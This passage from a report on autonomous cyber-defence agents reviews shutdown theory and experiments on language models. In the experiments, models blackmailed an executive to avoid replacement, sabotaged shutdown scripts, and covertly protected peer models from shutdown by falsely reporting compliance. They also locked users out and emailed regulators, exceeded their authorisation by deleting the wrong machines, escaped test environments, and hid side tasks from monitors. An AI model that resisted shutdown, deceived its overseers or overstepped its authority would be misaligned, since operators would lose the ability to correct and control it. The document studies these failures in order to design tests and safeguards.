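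Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, found a similar weakness that doesn't require an impostor. In his example, a software assistant must decide whether to book a hotel for its owner. It assigns equal probability to every value the hotel could have for her, from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she really wants. But if the answer is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time, because the assistant mishears or she misjudges her own wishes, booking without asking is better.

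Neth distinguishes deferring to the owner from learning from the owner. An agent that can hear the owner's answer and then decide for itself loses nothing by listening, but it may ignore the answer. He also argues that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may not want to listen at all, because the answer could mislead it. This kind of caution might well appeal to someone designing a security system.

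These results strengthen the case against letting a defender refuse a recognised operator's order. Once an order has passed authentication, the defender should carry it out under a fixed rule, even if it still estimates a high chance that an impostor sent the order.

### Whether present defenders have long-range goals

These arguments do not apply to much existing defensive software. A program that isolates a machine whenever a signature matches does not compare possible futures, and neither does a playbook that runs through its steps. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to make simple agents shut down when a button is pressed. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it. Hammar's defender does plan ahead, but his model contains no off switch, so the defender's thresholds cannot take one into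 account. An agent built on a language model may pursue a goal only for the length of one task.

But even a short-lived goal can create a conflict. If an agent has five minutes of work left on an incident, an order to stop now prevents it from finishing. Thornley's third theorem requires only that the agent sometimes give up a smaller gain now for a larger one later, which any useful planner must do. Some designers also ask for persistence directly. AICA, the proposed military agent, plans several steps ahead, and its stated responsibilities include self-preservation.

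The objection is therefore strong for fixed rules and playbooks and weaker for agents that write their own plans. An operator who replaces a playbook with a planning agent should reconsider the question, even if both products have the same name and permissions.

### Whether a narrow system can know about its operators

Thornley gives MuZero, an AI program that plays board games, as an example of a system that people can safely switch off whatever its goal. MuZero has no information about the people who could stop it and no way to interfere with them. A defender trained only to recognise and remove malware might seem equally harmless.

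Unlike a chess position, a defender's data contains a lot of information about administrators, including their logins, the services they stop and the settings they change. A defender built on a language model has also learned from ordinary text what administrators do and that they can switch software off.

A system can learn to avoid interruption without any concept of a person. If an administrator kept stopping the program during training, and isolating that administrator's laptop tended to be followed by longer runs and higher rewards, the training algorithm would make that action more likely, even if the program did not represent whose laptop it was.

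A defender could learn to avoid interruptions only if interruptions occurred during training. One trained in a simulator without operators has had no chance to learn this, but it has not learned to accept shutdown either. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the training included shutdown orders, what happened to the defender's score afterwards, and whether any available action could have prevented the orders.

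### Whether designers can train obedience directly

The simplest remedy may be to reward a system for stopping when its operators ask. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that Thornley's first theorem overlooks preferences that depend on whether someone has made a request, because an agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent to defying one. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could do harm.

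Thornley doubts that designers could be confident in such training, because they cannot yet predict or explain AI behaviour well and "tampering with the button" is a complicated idea. A defender might learn never to block a stop command but still revoke the certificate an operator needs to send one, as part of an otherwise sensible response to stolen credentials. Soares and colleagues make a related objection to penalising each kind of resistance separately. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. A penalty for known forms of manipulation leaves the agent with an incentive to find others.

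Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that a trained agent may avoid shutdown in new situations. Training restricts what an agent does in the situations it meets, but many reward functions would produce the same behaviour there. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it may avoid shutdown in a new situation, because most of them could favour doing so. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. He argues that an AI model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned something general about theft. It could learn something equally general about shutdown requests.

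Thorstad's reply persuasively counters the claim that training teaches nothing about new situations, but it does not show that obedience will always carry over to them. He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing would destroy humanity. He does not expect its critics to deny that some future systems will resist in some situations if nobody intervenes. A defender that keeps a hospital server isolated overnight causes much less harm than destroying humanity would, and it may have no clear sign that it is causing any. How well obedience learned in training holds up in practice has to be tested through experiments on AI models.

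Defenders also pose a training problem that a household robot might not. Designers cannot reward a defender for obeying every stop order, because some come from intruders and may be identical to genuine ones. If the model itself has to learn which orders to refuse, it practises behaviour that would be dangerous if it mistook an operator for an intruder. It is safer to have separate software authenticate each order and forward only those that pass. Designers can then train the model to obey every stop order it receives.

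## Testing whether AI systems act against their operators

Theory can show when an agent would gain by resisting its operators, but only experiments can show whether existing systems do so. Since 2025, researchers have given language models simulated jobs, set up a conflict with the people in charge and recorded what the models did. Most were general-purpose assistants, but vendors now build security agents on the same kind of model.

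A model that acts against its operator may have misidentified the operator, resisted them, or followed a badly framed instruction, such as an order to finish a job whatever happens. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether the models resisted clear orders or followed confused ones.

### Locking out a user who was doing wrong

The closest experimental parallel to a defender acting against its own operator comes from tests of Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic described the tests in the model's system card, a report on testing that developers publish with a new model.

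Testers showed the model serious wrongdoing by its user and gave it access to a command line. They also put a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic reports that under these conditions the model frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and police.

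In one published transcript, the model manages information for a simulated pharmaceutical company. The system prompt instructs it to act boldly and follow its conscience, even against "routine procedures or expectations". While working on a simple, loosely related question from a simulated employee, the model finds evidence that executives plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the regulator. It emails a summary to the regulator and a news organisation before the user can intervene.

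The model knew it was locking out its own users. The system prompt explains much of this behaviour, because it invited the model to put its own judgment above theirs. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat milder behaviour with subtler prompts. It advises caution with such instructions because an agent may be acting on incomplete or misleading information, as security agents often are. For example, an administrator who copies the whole customer database the night before moving it to a new server looks like a thief, and a defensive agent told to act boldly might lock the administrator out and write to the police.

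Anthropic reports a broader count from its automated audits, but no separate rate for lockouts. In each audit, an AI model, the auditor, played the user and simulated any tools the model under test tried to use. Investigators wrote 207 instructions for the auditor, covering temptations to evade safeguards, attempts at manipulation and some deliberately bizarre situations. A classifier then searched 414 conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested.

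| Model | Conversations with such actions | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 9% |

The difference between 58 and 36 probably isn't due to chance, though the difference between 58 and 45 could easily be. Anthropic warns that the absolute level of its audit scores depends on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios, so the 14 percent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations end this way. Opus 4 also often took more extreme actions than the other models. It showed a harmless form of the same initiative in programming, where it tended to tidy up much more code than the user had asked it to change.

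Early versions of the model followed harmful system prompts far too readily. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training data that included such prompts, though it doubts this was the sole cause. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found more strategic deception in one of these early versions than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release that version.

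In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic attributes the results largely to the model deferring too much to its instructions. It did not have results from these tests for the final version, but judged from similar scenarios that the final version behaved roughly like other models in use. An operator can't rely on that judgment for a security agent instructed in its system prompt to stop intruders at any cost.

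### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would resist being replaced. The testers gave the model fictional emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to Notebookcheck, it threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs. The model normally used milder methods, such as appeals to management, and turned to blackmail when the testers had removed those options.

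In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study that tested 16 models from several companies. Salib (2025) describes its scenarios in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Each model worked as an email agent for a simulated company and could read the company's messages and send its own. In most versions, it had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The testers then created one of three conflicts.

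| Conflict | Harmful action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| An executive having an affair plans to replace the model | Blackmailing the executive | 79–96% for five leading models |
| The company abandons the model's goal, and a competitor asks for confidential plans | Leaking the plans | From 4% to 100% across 16 models |
| The executive is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen | Cancelling the emergency alert | About 60% on average, from 0% to 94% |

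Random error is an unlikely explanation, because in the comparison condition, where the models faced no threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone and only one model leaked, in one run out of 100. In the leaking scenario with a conflict over goals, the testers took care to assure the models that refusing would not lead to replacement. Every model still leaked at least sometimes, so a conflict over goals was enough to cause leaks without any threat to the model.

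The prompts were also less forceful than Apollo's. Testers never told the models to put the goal above everything else, and in some versions they gave no explicit goal. The models still caused harm at high rates when they learned that their replacement would share their goals. In one such run, Opus 4 correctly identified the executive but wrote that his written assurance about this "cannot be verified". If a security agent reasoned this way, an administrator could not get it to stand down by promising that its successor would protect the network just as well. Salib cautions, however, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

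The scenarios gave the models few harmless ways to avoid replacement. Some of the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, which discouraged the model from trying to persuade him itself. Salib accepts that without those emails many models would have tried persuasion first. The 96 percent rate is therefore evidence of what a model may do when it has only harmful ways to avoid replacement. To estimate how often a real email agent would blackmail its manager, we would also need to know how often it would face that situation.

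Another objection is that a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently. When Anthropic asked the models to consider whether they were being tested, they misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected they were, which would make the measured rates too low. In the audits for the Opus 4 system card, a classifier found possible remarks about being in a test in five of 414 conversations for Opus 4 and 18 for Sonnet 4. These counts miss any conversations in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

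Some of Anthropic's scenarios were hard to believe. In one, Opus 4 made an unauthorised copy of itself after finding evidence that its creators would replace it with a model built for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic describes this evidence as "stretching the limits of plausibility". A scenario in which an administrator stops a faulty defender during a backup would be more believable, because this happens in ordinary work.

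### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models in a much more ordinary conflict. In May 2025, it gave them a series of maths problems and arranged for their computer to shut down before they had finished. In the prompt, Palisade warned the models that this might happen and asked them to allow it. It ran each test 100 times, then repeated it without the request, and counted the runs in which the model sabotaged the shutdown script. The table combines figures reported by TheBlaze and in Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*.

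| Model | Sabotaged runs, with the request | Sabotaged runs, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | More than 12 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | 79 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1 | More than 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that explicitly asked o3 to allow shutdown reduced its sabotage from 79 runs to seven. Most of the sabotage therefore depended on the prompt's wording, but seven failures after an explicit request would still be a serious problem in a defensive system. According to Futurism, xAI's Grok complied every time it received the request.

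In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, Palisade suggested that when developers train models such as o3 on maths and coding problems, they may accidentally reward them more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not vary the training. If it is right, security agents may be especially prone to the problem, because their training consists largely of overcoming an opponent who tries to stop them.

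Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade followed this with a 2026 study of 13 models, which Thorstad examines in detail. Each model ran a command to fetch its next maths problem. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

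Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions to comply with shutdown. The first version cut the resistance rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. When told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

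### What clearer instructions changed

The maths tests required the models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated whether this conflict could explain Palisade's early results. They told three leading models explicitly that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Thorstad reports that the resistance then disappeared completely.

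The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model protecting itself should have resisted more after hearing this. This is good evidence that these three models had misunderstood what the testers wanted, at least in this task. It does not explain Anthropic's blackmail results, in which the threat of replacement seemed to prompt the blackmail.

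Thorstad draws a similar conclusion about Palisade's later study. He points out that continuing to solve maths problems harmed nobody, that one study of one task cannot support broad claims, and that most of the resistance to clear requests came from Grok 4. He reads the results for the other 12 models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair response to the claim that all advanced models resist shutdown, but a company builds its security agent on one model, and if that model were Grok 4, the other models' results would not reduce its risk.

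During an incident, a defender's motive for disobeying matters less to an operator than to a researcher. Suppose an administrator orders a defender to stop, but it isolates another 40 laptops because its instructions also say to finish responding to every incident. The company loses as much work as it would if the defender had resisted deliberately. The motive does affect the remedy, because a clearer instruction would probably fix a misunderstanding within minutes, whereas a model that resists clear orders needs retraining, replacement or an off switch that it cannot affect.

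An operator should state in the system prompt that a genuine order to stop overrides any unfinished work, and describe exactly what stopping involves, since clearer wording takes almost no effort. Separate software still has to check that the order is genuine.

### Protecting another model

Companies may run several agents at once and have one supervise or switch off another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, describes tests of whether models would carry out such orders. The researchers tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model, which they call its peer, and let it read about its past dealings with that peer.

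All the models sometimes protected the peer by introducing errors into their work, changing system settings to disable the shutdown process, pretending to comply, or copying the files that make up the peer to another location. They did this even when the peer had been uncooperative, but more often when it had been cooperative, and the rate reached 99 percent in the most extreme case. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

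Unlike the models that concealed what they were doing, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out shutdowns, according to SOFX's *AI Models Secretly Schemed to Prevent Each Other From Being Shut Down* (2026). It called them "unethical" and argued that the models facing shutdown deserved a chance to appeal. An open refusal is a nuisance, but it lets the operator know to use another method. If a model falsely reports that it has shut down a peer, a faulty defensive system could keep running for hours without the operator's knowledge.

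A common criticism of shutdown experiments is that their prompts encourage the behavior being tested. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, and that the team said businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. Nobody had told the models in the Berkeley research to protect their peers, which answers this criticism. Dawn Song, who led that research, replied that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the goal's importance.

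The models did receive another cue, the record of their relationship with the peer. A model may have learned from human writing that people protect their colleagues. The researchers leave the cause open. The possibilities they list are imitation of human patterns, a general reluctance to harm other agents and a genuine tendency towards preservation. The cue is fairly realistic, however, because security agents that share alerts and divide up incidents would build up a similar record of cooperation.

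The finding raises the opposite danger to the one in the Blue-17 scenario, where an imagined military agent destroyed another agent's software on weak evidence. If a defender kept isolating healthy servers, an agent that protected other agents might inflate its performance report, hiding the problem from the people deciding whether to switch the defender off. An operator can measure each defender's mistakes directly instead of relying on another agent's reports, and can keep the controls for stopping a defender where other agents can't reach them.

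### Going beyond what the operator allowed

Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mostly about a different problem, acting without permission. *Computer Security*, an article from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does mention a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used sabotage to avoid being turned off, despite an instruction to allow it. The article gives no number of trials, rate of sabotage or comparison condition, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its wording also closely resembles Palisade's 2025 description of o3, so CERN may have attributed an old result to a new model.

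Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that in about 0.25 percent of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. The rate was much higher than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task".

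OpenAI's system card describes a case in which a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It exceeded its authority but stopped when the user objected, so the case is not evidence of resistance. An autonomous defensive system would make the same mistake if it could not find the server it had permission to isolate and isolated another instead.

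At a rate of one task in 400, a security agent that handled 200 incidents a day would exceed its authority about once every two days. The rate might well be different in security work, where the agent has more power over other people's machines and more reason to hurry.

According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it emerged in the summer of 2026 that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. CERN describes another case, in which an AI agent created a fake account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to spread malicious software and also tried to steal developers' passwords.

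Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. The agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. According to CERN, they were taking part in an internal evaluation that measured models' skill by prompting them to attempt complex attacks.

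None of these accounts describes a system defending itself against shutdown or against its operators. OpenAI's agents carried out the kind of attack the evaluation called for, but against a company outside the evaluation. The incidents do show that capable agents may cross boundaries their operators thought were secure, so the operator of a defensive system should test whether the limits placed on it hold.

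Greater persistence may make agents harder to contain. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and less likely to seek authorisation. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than its predecessors, but that it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. Pearl does not report any sign that it was trying to escape control.

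### Separating mistaken identity, unclear instructions and resistance

None of the experiments described here put a deployed security agent in conflict with its own administrators. Anthropic's lockout tests used a general assistant and a user who was doing something seriously wrong. Prinos and Brush's laboratory study used a commercial defender, but nobody ordered it to stop.

A company or vendor could test a security agent on a copy of a real network by changing one condition at a time. For example, a genuine administrator could log in at night, either for routine maintenance or to order the agent to stop. Testers would repeat each case 1,000 times and count how often the agent locks the administrator out. They would control all the logs, so no outsider could have planted instructions there. The results in this table are invented.

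| Help given to the defender | Lockouts during maintenance | Lockouts after an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 |
| Proof of the administrator's identity | 10 | 60 |
| Proof of identity, and a clear rule that genuine orders to stop come first | 10 | 15 |

Without proof of identity or a clear rule, the defender locks out 40 administrators who have not tried to stop it. Proof of identity prevents 30 lockouts whether or not the administrator has ordered the defender to stop, so those were cases of mistaken identity. But an order to stop still adds 50 lockouts, even though the defender now knows who gave it. The clear rule prevents nearly all of these, which suggests that the defender had been following an unclear instruction. The remaining difference, between 10 lockouts without an order and 15 with one, could easily be chance.

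If the last figure had stayed at 60 despite the clear rule, the testers would have strong evidence that the system resists an operator it recognises. Someone who ran only the first test after an order to stop would know that 90 administrators had lost access, but not whether to improve the identity checks, rewrite the instructions or replace the model.

By this standard, the maths experiments mostly revealed unclear instructions, with Grok 4 as the main exception. Anthropic's blackmail scenario comes closer to resistance, because the models had information about who the executive was and nobody had told them to put their goal first. The company's lockout tests fall in between, because the prompt encouraged the model to act on its own judgment but did not tell it to lock anyone out.

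### What a test of a security agent should measure

The most important result is how long the defender takes to stop completely after a genuine order. Testers should check this from another machine. They should also record each time the defender isolates something new after the order, tries to restart, or makes a false statement about what it has done.

A defender may also prevent a shutdown order from arriving. In the days before the order, it might disable the administrator's account, revoke a certificate or close the remote service that carries the command. Any of these could be a sensible security measure, so testers need to compare how often they happen when a shutdown is scheduled and when it isn't. This comparison is only useful if the defender can learn about the schedule, for instance from an email or a maintenance calendar.

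The test should include orders from impostors, because otherwise a defender could get a perfect score by obeying everyone. If separate software authenticates the orders, testers should send forged orders through that software and genuine orders through both the software and the defender. They should give genuine orders during both false alarms and real attacks. A defender that stops promptly when it has detected no threat may behave differently when it has just misclassified a nightly backup as ransomware, which is when the operator is most likely to need it to stop.

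Testers should count open refusal and concealed resistance separately. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could complete a harmful task alongside its main work without alerting a monitoring model. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded in 19 percent of attempts when its reasoning was hidden. Because Opus 4 was told to do the harmful task, these figures measure its ability to conceal harmful actions, not its inclination to take them. They suggest that testers should run each scenario both with and without access to the defensive system's reasoning, since a real operator may not have that access.

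Detecting rare failures requires many test runs. If a defender resists one order in 400, a test of 100 orders has a 78 percent chance of finding no failures. Testers would need about 1,200 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They should vary the administrator, the time of day, the wording of the order and the type of incident, because repeated runs of one scenario may all succeed or fail for the same reason. They should also report how often the defender remarks that it is in a test.

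The defender must not be able to alter the scoring rules or records, because it could otherwise give itself a good score. Apart from that, it should have the same system prompt, tools and permissions in the test that it will have in use. A test with a politely worded prompt would be a poor guide to how the defender would behave if the company then told the installed version to protect the network at any cost.

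Good results apply only to the version tested. A newer model can be worse at seeking permission, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, so a vendor should repeat the tests before installing one in a security agent.

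## Supervising, stopping and answering for a system that acts faster than people

Tests before installation cannot cover every situation a defensive system will meet, so someone has to supervise it afterwards. The supervisor may have only seconds to notice a mistake, and may not know enough in that time to make a better choice than the system did. Researchers and officials disagree about whether people should step in at that moment or do their work in advance.

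### Whether to intervene in real time

Kott, Ligo and Linkov argue in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* that a manual defence may respond to attacks such as spreading ransomware only after the damage is done. They accept that an autonomous defender can also cause harm, but argue that a person who intervenes while it is acting may increase the harm. They think people should instead shape the defender's training, goals and constraints beforehand.

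An operator who interrupts a response partway through could make things worse. Suppose a defensive agent moves customers from an infected payment server to a clean one and then isolates the infected server. An operator who sees only the first step might think an intruder is diverting traffic and reverse it. The agent would then isolate the server the customers were using. Kott therefore asks for a coordination protocol to keep an agent and a remote control centre from interfering with each other.

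*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where it means the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. An autonomous defender would likewise have authority to act only within specified conditions, and only if every action was bounded, interruptible by people, recoverable and possible to reconstruct from evidence. The owner would need logs that reveal tampering, a role for people in the response, prepared procedures for undoing it, and controls that put the system into a safe state.

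Governments take a similar view. On 1 May 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US told organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly. TinyFish, a technology vendor, quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". CISA lists limits on autonomy and robust oversight among the recommendations. A consultancy's summary, *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*, includes always keeping a human in the loop. Taken literally, that last recommendation would rule out autonomous defenders, because a person would have to approve every action.

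In practice the two positions overlap. Kott wants his agent to contact a person in exceptional cases, and Kang and colleagues would let a defender act alone within its approved conditions. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA's December 2026 advice combines faster containment with advance authorisation. The remaining dispute is whether a person can decide better than the machine in the time available. Two military cases support very different answers.

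### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them, either automatically or on its crew's command. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

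The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several linked causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to the wider picture of the airspace. The crew were fully trained, but they had been taught to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

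On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The crew had kept their launchers on standby to prevent a repeat of the first accident. When a missile track appeared, a commander ordered them to make the launchers ready, intending only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

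In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Such a procedure would suit a dense missile attack, in which nobody could assess every target, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, spread over a month. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. Network defenders face the same base-rate problem. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

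Both sides of the dispute can draw on these findings. In the Tornado case, requiring a person to approve the shot did not prevent it. The classification criteria and the training were settled before the crew saw the aircraft, which supports Kott's emphasis on preparation. Yet the crew could have chosen to wait, and a short delay would probably have saved the airmen. They had little information that gave them a reason to wait, and their training discouraged it. A security analyst with a minute to approve a containment is in the same position if the screen shows only the defender's verdict.

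### What Petrov knew in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received alerts from early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

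Petrov later told interviewers that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since so few would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after a launch. The warning system could check whether its sensor readings looked like a launch, but it had no information about how a nuclear war was likely to begin.

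A rough calculation shows how much that knowledge could matter. Suppose the alarm alone put the chance of an attack at 50 percent, and that one in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few missiles would then lower the chance of an attack to about 2 percent.

Petrov's success is only one case, and it is famous because it ended well. He said he was never certain, and he thought colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. The designers could have built some of his knowledge into the system, for example by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor. But a rule can cover only the possibilities its writers foresaw, while Petrov could ask whether the whole picture made sense.

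A network analyst can sometimes do the same. The analyst may know that thousands of files were rewritten because the company is moving its backups this weekend, which is information the defender may lack. This helps only if the analyst has time to act on it. Petrov had minutes, but a defender protecting the brakes of a moving vehicle may have less than a second.

### Analysts who accept the machine's verdict

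Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of looking for evidence themselves. It can lead them to act on a false alarm or miss an attack that the machine did not report.

In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an October 2026 article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reported that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those working without it. The figure probably comes from a Microsoft trial with a closely matching ratio, which Bono (2025) described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

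Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly divided them into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent. A control group of 52 worked without it. The remaining 59 received the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

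The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono invented some. In each analyst's queue, he labeled one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious." He supplied explanations to match, for instance by attaching the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email to a fake one. He also told the analysts how reliable the agent was. Its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80 percent of the time, and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95 percent.

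| Email and AI verdict | Analysts wrong with the AI | Analysts wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |

The ratio of nearly three to one in the second row is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies only to attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. The AI had correctly flagged four of the five malicious emails in each queue. It changed which attacks the analysts missed but had little effect on the total, as analysts with the AI missed an average of 0.94 of the five and those without it missed 0.89.

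Accepting the AI's verdict was also fairly sensible under the trial's scoring rules. One of the 20 emails the AI cleared in each queue was malicious. Based on the control group's results, analysts working without the AI would have flagged that email 83 percent of the time, along with about seven of the 19 harmless ones, so an email they found suspicious had only about an 11 percent chance of being malicious. Bono awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so overruling the AI raised an analyst's expected score only when that chance exceeded 20 percent. If a missed attack did 50 times as much harm as a needless investigation, the threshold would be 2 percent, and accepting the AI's verdict on emails that looked suspicious would be a serious mistake.

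Bono concludes that people need not look at emails the agent clears. Skipping those emails accounts for most of the gain in speed, which reached 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute of analysts' time. Microsoft sells the agent, but the data support part of the conclusion, since analysts who see an all-clear tend to agree with it. Even so, they caught just over half of the false all-clears, and without review they would have caught none. A company could instead have people check a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the agent's verdict, so that they judge independently.

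### What a human veto is worth

An autonomous defender does its damage when it wrongly classifies something as malicious. In Bono's trial, 54 percent of analysts agreed when an email was wrongly flagged. The control group misjudged the same emails almost as often, so there is little sign of automation bias. But if these analysts had held a veto, they would have prevented fewer than half of the mistaken responses and blocked 12 percent of the justified ones.

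For the imaginary payment server from earlier, these error rates give a rough value for a veto. Stopping the server by mistake costs $200,000, and stopping it during a real attack avoids a $500,000 loss. Suppose a review takes five minutes, during which a real attacker does $50,000 of damage. Suppose also that a better-informed reviewer, who phones the server's owner, stops 90 percent of mistaken responses and only about 1 percent of justified ones. The table compares reviewing 100 proposals to stop the server with acting on them at once.

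| Justified proposals | Reviewer sees only the AI's evidence | Reviewer also calls the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | $6.5 million worse | $0.8 million worse |
| 40 of 100 | $1.4 million better | $8.6 million better |

When the defender is usually right, the delay from review does more harm than the vetoes prevent, even with a good reviewer. Review is worthwhile when the defender is often wrong, particularly if the reviewer has information of their own. Kott's argument is therefore strongest for accurate defenders and fast attacks, while a veto is most justified if the defender is unreliable, the attack is slow and someone can make a telephone call. Judging emails is a different task from judging containments, so an operator would need to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

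### Alarms that nobody investigates

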